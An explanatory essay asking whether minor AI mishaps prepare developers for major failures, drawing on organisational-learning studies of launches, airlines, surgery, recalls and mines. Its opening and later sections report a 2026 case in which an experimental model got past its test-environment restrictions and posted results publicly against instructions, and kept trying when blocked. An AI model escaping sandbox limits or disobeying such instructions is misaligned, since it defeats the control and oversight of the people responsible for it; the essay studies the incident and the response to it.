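# Do minor public AI mishaps make developers better at handling major ones?

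## What does it mean to say that small failures prepare developers for large ones?

AI companies discover many of the faults in their systems only through use. In 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told an experimental model to post the results of an exercise only to the company's internal chat. The model got past the restrictions on its test environment and published the results on a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the entry and, after this and similar incidents, paused internal use of the model (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

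Many people in and around the AI industry expect developers of a young technology to make mistakes, and think the early, minor ones will teach them to avoid or contain major ones. If that is true, releasing imperfect systems early is partly a form of safety work; otherwise, a long run of harmless embarrassments is no reason to feel reassured.

A *mishap* is a failure of an AI system that becomes public and does limited, recoverable harm. A *major failure* does harm that is severe, widespread or hard to reverse. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late intervention. Near misses are easy to overlook because they look like successes from the outside. The research review *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) uses the term "spurious success" for a faulty process that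 happens to end well, and argues that organisations learn less where such cases are common.

Developers also respond to failures in different ways. A developer may issue a *patch*, which removes the fault that people saw but leaves its underlying causes in place. It may also build *capacity*, which is an organisation's ability to notice, diagnose, contain and correct failures it has not met before. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky meant something close to this when he described a general ability to look into problems, learn and respond, even when nobody can foresee what the problem will be (quoted in Sutcliffe and Vogus, *Organizing for Resilience*, 2003).

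### Three versions of the claim

The idea that small failures prepare developers for large ones can mean at least three things. The *recurrence claim* is that a mishap stops the same fault from coming back. The more ambitious *prevention claim* is that mishaps make major failures less likely, including kinds that nobody has yet seen. The *response claim* is that even if major failures come just as often, a developer that has had mishaps will detect them sooner and contain them better.

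The recurrence claim is the easiest to collect evidence for, and much of the research on learning from failure addresses it. Dahlin and colleagues define such learning as finding failures, analysing their causes and putting solutions in place to prevent "similar" ones. But the evidence can mislead, because a *recurrence* is a later failure with the same underlying cause, and it may look nothing like the original. A patch can stop the visible fault from reappearing while the underlying cause continues to produce other failures.

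Fixing the faults behind small failures may not prevent large ones. Suppose a system contains a hundred faults, ninety of which can only embarrass the developer and ten of which could lead to a major failure. If ten mishaps expose ten of the embarrassing faults and the developer repairs each one perfectly, all ten dangerous faults remain. But if one weak testing process let all hundred through, and the mishaps led the developer to fix that process, the dangerous faults would become rarer too. Whether small failures help prevent large ones therefore depends on how far they share causes and whether the developer addressed those causes. *Carry-over* is the extent to which learning from small failures reduces large ones or improves the response to them. In 2021, Angeli, Meeus and Metz wrote in *All failures are not made equal* that researchers still did not know whether and how experiences of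 different types of failure interact.

The response claim needs its own evidence because preventing trouble and containing it depend on different habits. *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* discusses five such habits that Karl Weick and colleagues had identified. Three help organizations anticipate problems: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, and close attention to day-to-day operations. The other two, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise, help them contain problems that have already arisen. A developer can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a developer with excellent pre-release tests may have so few emergencies that its staff have never practised shutting down a system that customers depend on.

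After the repository episode, OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is decent evidence for the recurrence claim, but replaying old situations provides little evidence about new ones.

### The strategy of small losses

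*Learning Through Failure: The Strategy of Small Losses* (Sitkin, 1992) makes the best-known theoretical case for learning from minor failures. Sim Sitkin, a management scholar at Duke University, argued that organisations need a supply of modest failures to learn. Failures show people where their assumptions are wrong, whereas success gives them little reason to re-examine what they believe.

Small failures may be easier to learn from than disasters, even though disasters get more attention. Under serious threat, decision-makers tend to seek less varied information and consider fewer responses, a pattern psychologists call threat rigidity. Sutcliffe and Vogus explain that this finding encouraged theories, including Sitkin's, that recommend keeping the threat small. But they think such theories accept rigidity too readily, since some organisations adapt well even to large shocks from outside.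 They attribute that ability to training, discretion for the people who know the work, and teams with varied experience. If they are right, mishaps are one of several ways to build the ability to adapt, and a developer could build much of it without waiting for anything to go wrong.

Sitkin did not think that every small failure is useful. McGrath (2023), in *Are you squandering your intelligent failures?*, sets out his five conditions, most of them with a reason attached:

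- The failure results from a planned action, so that people can tell why things went wrong.
- The outcome was genuinely uncertain. A failure that anyone could have predicted adds no information.
- The scale is modest, so that no catastrophe results.
- The response is fast, so that little time passes between the outcome and its interpretation.
- The domain is familiar enough for people to draw a lesson and use it elsewhere in the organisation.

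McGrath would add that people should state their assumptions explicitly and fix in advance the points at which they will test them.

OpenAI's experimental model meets these conditions fairly well. The company had planned a limited, monitored trial, could not have known the result, and stepped in before the damage grew. A chatbot that embarrasses its maker after a general release is a more doubtful case. It meets the planning condition only if somebody wrote down beforehand what the release was supposed to test.

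The theory is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, greater uncertainty usually means less familiarity. The newer a system's behaviour, the more developers could learn from a failure, but the harder the failure is to interpret. OpenAI's earlier models would typically stop when they hit a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying, and the company's existing tests had not captured the resulting failures. Second, AI developers have less control over the scale of a failure. Sitkin's manager decides how much to risk on an experiment, while an AI developer can decide how many people get access to a system but has much less say over what it does once they have it.

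### Correcting an error and revising an assumption

Two developers can learn from the same mishap at quite different depths. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, gave the standard account of the difference, and his *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) explains it with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, but it has no way to check whether 68 is the right setting. Argyris called this kind of correction single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, people also question the objective or policy that produced the action.

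Argyris held that the vast majority of learning in organisations is single-loop. Budgets, quality controls and audits are meant to keep work within stated policy, and they do this reasonably well as long as the policy is sound. Errors become harder to find and fix when the remedy would require people to reconsider the policy itself, or would get a person or department into trouble.

Argyris gives the example of a large newspaper whose top managers treated their dealings with one another as contests to win. Most of them insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. Argyris doubted it but helped them get the technical advice. A year later, certain errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones had become entangled in the new system, which hid them. This is worrying for anyone who counts patches as progress, because a patch can fix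 the error it targets and make a deeper fault harder to see.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives a modest AI example. The company had expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, because people had written such articles by hand in earlier influence operations. It therefore capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI responded by revising its view of the threat, and came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. Only adjusting the cap would have been a single-loop response.

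That is double-loop learning by the company's own account, though the assumption was probably easy to give up. The capacity for it requires more than one such revision. Relatedly, Argyris wrote that an organisation that learns must also be able to recognise when it *cannot* identify and correct its errors.

### Iterative deployment

AI companies have a doctrine called *iterative deployment* that closely resembles Sitkin's strategy. It means releasing AI systems in steps so that problems appear, and developers correct them, while the stakes are low.

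In a 2022 post with Miles Brundage as first author, OpenAI described this mainly as a working practice. The company started new models with small groups of users, watched how people used them, reviewed incidents, and tried to apply the lessons before launching more widely. Its strongest evidence was that its forecasts had been off. OpenAI had prepared mostly for political disinformation and malicious code. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Research alone probably wouldn't have revealed how common these uses were.

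By 2025 OpenAI had connected the practice to a theory of AI progress. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at any cognitive task, to arrive in one sudden jump. In such a "discontinuous" world, developers can only practice for that jump by treating today's weak systems with more caution than their abilities warrant. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". This is the prevention claim, and it depends heavily on the next system resembling the current one. OpenAI acknowledged this limit, writing that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms".

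OpenAI was more guarded in its 2026 account of its experimental model. It wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. By "deployment" it meant limited use inside the company, and its argument now relied much more on the response claim.

Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, objected to how OpenAI's 2025 statement described the history of GPT-2, a language model that the company announced in February 2019 and at first withheld, citing the risk of misuse. The statement gave that decision as an example of the outsized caution that belongs to a discontinuous view. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He said the release "was 100% consistent"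 with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

His larger worry was the burden of proof. He read the passage as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Brundage did not oppose learning by release. He had helped write the 2022 post and praised most of the new one, but he disputed the lesson OpenAI drew from an episode in which little went wrong. He seems to be right about the release itself, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons along the way, which is what iterative deployment means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, took the GPT-2 point further, arguing that a developer that remembers only having looked silly,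 without working out why the decision was a mistake, will respond too late when the danger is real.

### From a mishap to a new case

A mishap makes a developer better at handling something worse only if the developer notices the mishap, interprets it, diagnoses its cause, makes a change, retains what it learned, and applies that to a new case.

Routine errors can be hard to notice. *Failing to Learn and Learning to Fail (Intelligently)* (Cannon and Edmondson, 2005) describes how Kim Adcock, a doctor at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, used long-run data on mammogram readings to give individual radiologists feedback on their mistakes. Even expert readers get 10 to 15 per cent wrong, and without the data those errors went unnoticed. Interpretation comes next, since people must decide whether the event was a warning, a fluke or a sign that they had worried too much. The quarrel over GPT-2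 is about this step.

Diagnosis means finding the cause. Cannon's example is Alimta, an experimental cancer drug from Eli Lilly that appeared to have failed its trial. A mathematician whose job was to investigate failures found that the bad reactions were linked to a shortage of folic acid, so doctors could solve the problem by giving folic acid with the drug. Without that finding, the company might have dropped the drug. Change is the step outsiders usually hear about. In OpenAI's case, it included training the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and building a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, rather than checking each action separately as older controls did.

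The change then has to last. Staff leave and new models replace old ones, so a developer needs some way to retain what it learned, such as a *postmortem* (a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes to be made). Finally, somebody has to recognise that an old lesson applies to a new case, even if the two look quite different. Sutcliffe and Vogus write that accumulated knowledge makes it easier to absorb and use new knowledge, but that resilience in one situation may not transfer to another.

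If a developer completes each of the six steps in the chain four times out of five, given that it completed the one before, only about a quarter of its mishaps will ever help with a new case (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The four-in-five rate is illustrative, but it suggests why a company can be competent at every step and still learn less than the number of its fixes would imply.

The three claims also depend on different parts of the chain. Developers can patch a visible fault and keep it from recurring with only a shallow diagnosis, and without applying the lesson elsewhere. To prevent worse failures, they need to find the causes those failures share with the mishap, and then apply the lesson elsewhere. A team that never finds the cause of a mishap may still respond faster the next time, by raising the alarm and cutting off access sooner, provided it retains the practice.

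OpenAI reported one result that goes beyond replaying old situations. In the several weeks after it restored limited access to the experimental model, it observed no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. How reassuring this is depends on *exposure*, the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred, and OpenAI did not say how many sessions were run or how many hours the model worked.

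## Do organisations that fail do better afterwards?

Rocket makers, airlines, railroads and hospitals count both their attempts and their failures, so researchers can calculate a failure rate and check whether it falls after something goes wrong. Several statistical studies report that it does. But in 2017, two management scholars showed that a standard test for this can show apparent learning even in random numbers, which casts doubt on some of the earlier results.

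### Rockets, airlines and railroads

The management scholars Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published the main study of space launches in 2010. They examined more than 4,600 launches by companies and government programmes in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426, or about one in eleven, failed. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other factors. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail than those that had had none. Earlier successes did not bring a similar improvement.

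Madsen and Desai also added a term to their model to estimate how fast knowledge fades. After a year, organisations still had 89 per cent of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had gained from successes. If those rates held, knowledge from a failure would take about six years to halve, and knowledge from a success about eight months.

Organisations also learned more from larger failures, and little from small failures and near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes Desai's example of two space shuttle flights. On an Atlantis mission, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow it up. When insulation broke off Columbia, the shuttle and its crew of seven were lost, and investigators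 recommended 29 changes. The study therefore supports the idea that organisations learn from failure, but gives less reason to expect them to learn from minor mishaps.

Organisations can fail to apply lessons even after losing a rocket. After a Delta rocket failed in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters, and engineers developed new procedures and tools to protect it, but the same kind of failure happened again twelve years later. The Space Review attributes this to a wider problem in the launch industry, which usually works out what went wrong but has more trouble applying that knowledge to other cases.

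Airlines provide evidence on milder events. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. The airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents in that time. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a less serious event that affected safety or could have. The study compared each airline's accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures in each year with its record over the previous three years, giving older years less weight.

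Airlines with more past events had slightly fewer later. Each extra event in the weighted count was associated with a drop of about 0.04 in the yearly rate, which averaged about 4. The variety of causes mattered far more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured how widely each airline's events spread across them. An increase in this spread of one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference) was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures. Once the model included this measure, the number of past events had no detectable effect.

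An airline executive gave an example of how variety among accidents might help. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the drive covers on a plane's engines, which then lost oil in flight. The two accidents looked unrelated, but both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying in a company that prized on-time departures. Because the accidents were different, the airline looked for a deeper cause. If it had looked at either one alone, it might have just blamed the people involved.

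This kind of learning could prevent failures nobody has yet seen, but the evidence for it has limits. Airlines with many events also tend to have varied ones (the two measures have a correlation of 0.82), so estimates of their separate effects depend heavily on the statistical model. The benefit of variety did not extend to the major carriers, which seemed to improve with the whole industry's experience. The main analysis left out years in which an airline had no earlier events, because there were no causes to measure. It therefore compares airlines that had different kinds of trouble, and provides little evidence on whether an airline with mishaps becomes safer than one without.

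Haunschild and Sullivan found that having more past errors of a given type did not reduce an airline's later errors of that type, except among events with a single cause. This is their most surprising result, since one would expect airlines to find repeats of the same kind of error the easiest to prevent. They used past accidents to explain later accidents and, separately, past incidents to explain later incidents, so neither analysis can show whether minor incidents prepare an airline for a serious accident.

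Railroads often learned from other companies. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level the railroad aspired to, it benefited less from its own operations and accidents and more from those of other railroads. Their later paper, *My Accident or Yours?*, lists four ways companies can learn from failures. A company can analyse its own accidents, copy how others responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or come under new regulations based on patterns that investigators have found. A railroad could therefore become safer after a crash even if its own managers learned little from it.

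### Surgeons who lose patients

Failure can make individuals perform worse afterwards. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) analysed 6,516 operations by 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009. The surgeons were adopting a fairly new technique, bypass surgery on a beating heart. For each operation, the researchers counted the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of colleagues at the same hospital, defining a failure as a patient's death in hospital. They adjusted for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

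Each earlier death among a surgeon's patients increased the next patient's odds of dying by about 19 per cent. KC and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in a surgeon's own failures worsened results by 76 per cent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the surgeon's own successes improved them by 46 per cent. The same increase in colleagues' failures improved results by 37.5 per cent, though the evidence for this was weaker.

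KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, the finding that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. Surgeons may therefore look harder for a lesson in a colleague's failure than in their own. But the data could not show what surgeons were thinking, and a surgeon whose skills were declining for some other reason would have a similar record.

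If they are right, a hospital can learn from a death even when the surgeon who operated does not, which might explain why organisations seem to learn from failure when individuals do not. KC and colleagues speculate that launch organisations improved because they fired the managers of failed projects, and that they learned more from larger failures because more managers lost their jobs. For an AI developer, this would imply that the team responsible for a mishap should not be the only one to study it.

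A larger study suggests that the first few failures do help. Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park examined more than 300 surgeons who performed bypass operations at 133 Californian hospitals between 2003 and 2018. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that surgeons' performance at first rose as their failures accumulated, and then declined. The decline began later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialisation in patient care.

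*Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare* (Park, 2023) includes an earlier version of the study, with its method and reasoning. Lee and Park related each surgeon's accumulated failures to their patients' survival rate in the following period, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They argue that each failure gives a surgeon more to learn from, but that repeated failure wears down the motivation to learn. One of the 25 surgeons and physicians interviewed compared the mindset to that of a golfer who keeps slicing the ball and blames the club.

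Lee and Park warn that patients' deaths probably provoke stronger emotions and more excuses than failures in lower-stakes work. So the decline might be milder or come later among engineers whose chatbot has embarrassed their company.

### How random numbers can look like learning

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, began with a contradiction. Statistical studies tended to find strong learning from failure, whereas fieldwork, such as Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson's research in hospitals, suggested that it was rare. Bennett and Snyder suspected that part of the explanation lay in the regression that many of the statistical studies used. In its simplest form, it is:

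*failure on this attempt = a + b × (earlier successes) + c × (earlier failures) + chance*

"Failure on this attempt" equals 1 if the attempt fails and 0 if it succeeds. The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the data. If *c* is negative, organisations with more past failures are less likely to fail on this attempt, given the same number of past successes. Researchers take that as evidence of learning from failure. Similarly, a negative *b* would suggest learning from success.

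Bennett and Snyder tested the method on data in which nobody could have learned anything. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so the correct values of *b* and *c* were both zero. In the example they print, six attempts failed.

When the regression included only the count of earlier successes, it correctly gave an effect close to zero. When it also included the count of earlier failures, both effects became statistically significant. The value of *c* was −0.031, so each earlier failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, even though the true chance was only one per cent to begin with. Taken at face value, the result would mean that this imaginary organisation learned a great deal from its failures.

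Bennett and Snyder call one source of the error the induced slope. It comes from the way the regression counts the past, as a few rows from their example show:

| Attempt | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 0 | Success |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | Success |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | Failure |
| 12 | 10 | 1 | Success |
| 13 | 11 | 1 | Success |

Attempts 1 to 11 form the group with no earlier failures. Only attempt 11 failed, because a failure moves every later attempt into the next group. Each later group is also a run of successes that ends in a failure, except perhaps the final group, where the data may run out first. Within a group, failure therefore always comes when the count of successes is highest. Because the regression compares attempts with the same number of earlier failures, successes appear to make failure more likely.

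The real failure rate never changes, so if the predicted rate rises with every success, it has to fall somewhere else to fit the data. It falls whenever the count of failures goes up, which gives a false sign of learning from failure.

The other source of error, the unit root problem, affects the test of whether a result could be due to chance. If you toss a coin a thousand times and keep a running score of heads minus tails, the score can stay on one side of zero for hundreds of tosses, because every toss permanently changes the total. Statisticians call this a random walk, and running totals of successes and failures contain one.

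Ordinary significance tests assume that the effects of past chance events fade. In a random walk they persist, so the usual threshold for a significant result is wrong. Chance alone should produce a significant result about 5 per cent of the time, but in Bennett and Snyder's random data it did so closer to half the time. Collecting more data doesn't help, as the problem was just as bad in much larger data sets.

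### A different test, on liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder's alternative counts only the failures among the last few attempts. The short, fixed window keeps chance events from accumulating indefinitely, and dropping the count of successes removes the induced slope. They tested it on 1,000 sets of random data, using a window of five attempts, and the estimates correctly centred on zero. They then built learning into the data, so that each failure in the last five attempts lowered the chance of another by one percentage point. The test recovered that figure on average.

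They next studied 111,719 liver transplants performed in the United States from 1989 to 2011. About 1.1 per cent of the patients died within a day. For comparison, they first ran the standard regression on the 41,704 transplants at centres that had opened during the period. Each earlier death at a centre seemed to reduce a later patient's risk of death by about 0.17 percentage points, a highly significant result that matched the earlier research.

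Then they replaced the hospitals' real outcomes with deaths assigned at random, and the apparent benefit from learning doubled to about 0.35 points. The standard method produced this result even though they had adjusted for the centre and the year, so the controls that researchers typically add do not solve the problem. A coefficient from this kind of regression means little until someone has compared it with the result from random data of the same size.

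The sign of learning disappeared with the new test. If a patient died within a day of the transplant, the next patient at the same centre was about 70 per cent more likely to die within a day, an increase of 0.74 percentage points. This estimate is rough, and the next patient's risk could plausibly have been anywhere between 1 and 2.5 per cent. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier had no clear association with this risk.

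The increase does not prove that one death causes another. A centre that was short of staff for a month might lose two patients in a row for that reason, and such bad spells could also hide some real learning. The test also covers only about three months, because it spans ten transplants and a centre's transplants were nearly nine days apart on average. If a surgeon became more careful after a death, the effect should show up in that time, but the effect of a hospital changing its procedures after a year-long investigation would not. The result is therefore better evidence against quick learning than against slow reform. Bennett and Snyder say that it does not rule out learning from failure.

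### Which findings hold up

Bennett and Snyder list four earlier papers with similar regressions, on rockets, airlines, railroads and the Massachusetts surgeons. They did not reanalyse these papers, and they note that differences in design may make the two problems less severe. Some of the papers are considerably more exposed to these problems than others.

The rocket study is the most vulnerable. Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures, and their main finding, that failures help and successes don't, looks a lot like the false pattern in the random data. They let older experience fade, which should reduce the unit root problem, but they estimate that knowledge from failure fades slowly, and that estimate comes from the same kind of model. The finding may still be true, but it should carry little weight until someone checks it against random data.

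Bennett and Snyder's critique applies less strongly to the airline study. They include it because it combines past accidents with the airline's age, which grows steadily, much as a count of successes does. They tested a variant of this kind and found the same false learning. However, Haunschild and Sullivan counted events only from the previous three years, which is close to the fixed window that Bennett and Snyder recommend. Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding is also about the variety of causes rather than the number of failures, which is what the critique addresses.

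The airline results could also reflect regression to the mean, since an airline will usually do better after a few unlucky years whether or not it has learned anything. Haunschild and Sullivan reply that this would have reduced repeat errors of every kind, but they saw a reduction only for events with a single cause. That is a reasonable answer for repeat errors, but it does not settle whether regression to the mean affected the overall rate.

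The railroad study also used running totals, in logarithms. Its findings about learning from *other* companies' accidents are more reliable than those about learning from a railroad's own, because the induced slope arises only when the outcome and the count come from the same organisation. The unit root problem could still make its results look more certain than they are.

KC and colleagues also used running totals of both kinds, but found the opposite for surgeons' own records. The induced slope makes a person's own failures look helpful, so it cannot explain why they looked harmful in this study. If anything, the true harm may be larger than estimated. The study's significance tests are still open to doubt.

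Park replies directly to the critique. Lee and Park gave older failures less weight, and a statistical test found no unit root in their data. They also replaced the count of a surgeon's successes at the hospital concerned with the surgeon's total number of bypass operations across all hospitals. This may not be enough, because for a surgeon who works at only one hospital, that total is successes plus failures, and using it alongside the count of failures largely brings the successes back in. Bennett and Snyder got the same false result when they replaced the count of successes with a count of all attempts. The early improvement in Lee and Park's results could therefore be partly due to this bias. The later decline is harder to dismiss, because the bias works in the opposite direction.

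The finding that repeated failure can make individuals worse holds up best against the critique. The evidence that organisations improve after failing is weaker than it appears in the published results, and its most credible part is that airlines improved after failures with varied causes.

Bennett and Snyder suggest asking instead whether organisations with a particular practice, such as a certain way of reviewing failures, improve more after failing than organisations without it. A regression can test this by combining the number of failures with the presence of the practice, and it avoids both problems as long as it leaves out the count of successes. It could identify practices that help organisations learn from failure even if organisations on average learn nothing from it.

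## Does learning from small failures carry over to large ones?

Few studies test carry-over directly. Researchers would need to count small and large failures separately at the same companies, then see whether companies with more small failures later have fewer large ones. Medical device makers are good subjects because regulators grade their recalls by how much harm the fault could do.

Angeli and colleagues studied all the companies that issued high-severity and low-severity recalls of medical devices from 2009 to 2018. The companies learned strongly from both kinds of recall, but each kind reduced only later recalls of the same severity. Minor recalls had no detectable effect on serious ones. This is the most direct evidence on carry-over so far, and it fits the recurrence claim much better than the prevention claim.

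Companies with many large failures could not learn from their own small ones, and companies whose competitors had many small failures learned more slowly from their own. The reasons are unclear. A company in constant crisis may have no attention left for minor faults, and minor faults may seem a normal part of business when every competitor has them too. If something similar holds for AI, frequent mishaps across the industry could make each developer take its own less seriously.

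The source is a conference abstract that reports no effect sizes or margins of error, so it deserves less weight than a full paper. Serious recalls are also rarer than minor ones in most industries, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Bennett and Snyder's critique may also apply. If it does, the companies learned less from each kind of failure than the abstract suggests, but the critique does not easily explain why learning from one kind did not carry over to the other.

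*Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, an earlier study, also found that companies became less likely to have a recall as they gained experience with recalls. But a drop in total recalls could be almost entirely a drop in minor ones.

### Near misses that look dangerous

Lessons from near misses ought to carry over better than those from minor recalls, since near misses by definition could have ended in serious harm. Peter Madsen, who co-wrote the rocket study, and two risk researchers at Georgetown University tested this on US airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016). Using data from 1990 to 2007, they compared each airline with its own record at other times. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

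According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, but not to a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* lists other neglected near misses, including faulty cockpit displays, a crew member falling ill, and poor handling as a plane slows down after landing.

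Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss if they recognised its category and knew that category had caused accidents before. Airlines had learned from past disasters which small events to worry about. Ice on a wing, for example, is alarming because planes have crashed with ice on their wings. AI developers have far fewer disasters to learn from, so they may find it harder to tell which of their near misses matter.

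Madsen says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, and very few of these errors lead to an accident. Airlines can't investigate them all, so they need a filter, and the one they used was good at catching dangers they already knew about.

It missed the kind of risk behind Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. In March 2000 the plane came in steeply and fast to a fairly short runway at Burbank, California. It crashed through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had made this type of approach before without an accident. Madsen and colleagues see the case as an example of *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat a warning sign as acceptable because no disaster has followed it.

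Even good data on near misses can be hard to interpret. Over one month, monitoring equipment at four US airports recorded 40 occasions when aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, though none collided. Atlanta had the most, with 21, but these came from over 250,000 interactions between aircraft, a rate of about 8 per 100,000. Memphis had only five, but its rate was about 30 per 100,000. Madsen and colleagues ask whether frequent close calls at an airport like Atlanta mean that a collision is more likely there or that the staff are skilled at moving aircraft close together, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

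### Heinrich's triangle

H. W. Heinrich's 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* is a major source of the belief that small accidents are warnings of large ones. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, with the disabling injury at the top.

Heinrich also claimed that accidents at all three levels mostly have the same causes. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that people have confused this claim with his ratio ever since. A ratio doesn't show what causes the accidents. A factory with 300 paper cuts and one electrocution a year would fit the triangle quite well, but preventing the paper cuts would not make an electrocution less likely.

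The ratio varies. In 1976 Frank Bird, who analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies, put it at one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Figures from other industries and countries are quite different, but this matters little for carry-over, which depends on the second claim.

Heinrich's evidence for common causes was thin. He assigned a single cause to each of about 50,000 accidents, apparently by himself, and did not explain how he chose. The 1980 edition of his book, with two co-authors, rejected the idea, noting that handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent total disabilities but almost none of the lesser injuries.

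Wright replies that "handling materials" is an activity and not a cause. That is fair, since bad training could cause both a strained back and an electrocution. But a company that taught people how to lift after they strained their backs would not have fixed its wiring, so the 1980 figures are still a good reason to doubt that ordinary safety work carries over to serious accidents.

The same edition reported that over about 40 years US accident rates had fallen by 80 per cent, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by 67 per cent. The book treated this as a partial failure, but Wright thinks it suggests that the two rates are linked. Either reading is possible, because so much else about work changed in those decades.

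Wright ran a better test, coding 240 incidents at one British rail company for 21 kinds of cause. Some incidents involved deaths or injuries, some only damage, and some were near misses. Only three kinds of cause differed clearly in frequency between these levels of severity: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. She calls this qualified support for the idea that minor and severe incidents share causes.

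Her setting makes the result plausible. When a driver passes a red signal, the same mistake may be harmless or fatal, depending largely on where it happens and whether another train is in the way. Still, 240 incidents are too few to show that the other 18 causes were equally common at every level, and broad codes can hide differences between specific faults.

The safety researcher Andrew Hale proposed a compromise in which each type of event has its own triangle, instead of one triangle for a whole company. A near miss in which a chemical almost escapes may share its causes with a toxic release, while a fall on the stairs belongs to a different triangle. Hale found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant came from activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. According to Linda Wright, Tinline and Wright's 1993 comparison of chemical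 plants found little or no correlation between such injuries and accidental releases.

Kaplan, Battles and Mercer found a similar pattern in blood transfusion in 1998, when they compared the causes of near misses and actual failures in 371 reports. The causes did not differ detectably when the potential or actual harm was serious, but they did when it was trivial. The researchers set a very strict threshold for calling a difference real, which made it easier to conclude that serious near misses and failures had the same causes.

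### Small events and deaths in American mines

The largest study of the triangle covers 27,446 US mines. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used official records from 2000 to 2012 to test whether incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next. The table shows how much each extra event raised the odds of a death, before and after adjusting for hours worked and the other types of event.

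| One more event in the previous year | Odds of a death | Odds after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 37% higher |
| Injury with days lost or restricted duty | 10% higher | No clear change |
| Injury with treatment but no days lost | 19% higher | No clear change |
| Reportable event with no injury | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Much of the apparent effect came from mine size, since larger mines have more of every kind of event. After adjustment for size, the two middle categories of injury no longer predicted deaths, but events in which nobody was hurt still did. This is probably because about three-quarters of the injury-free events that mines must report were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. In Yorio and Moore's data, an event's potential harm therefore predicted deaths better than its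 actual harm, except when the actual harm was very severe.

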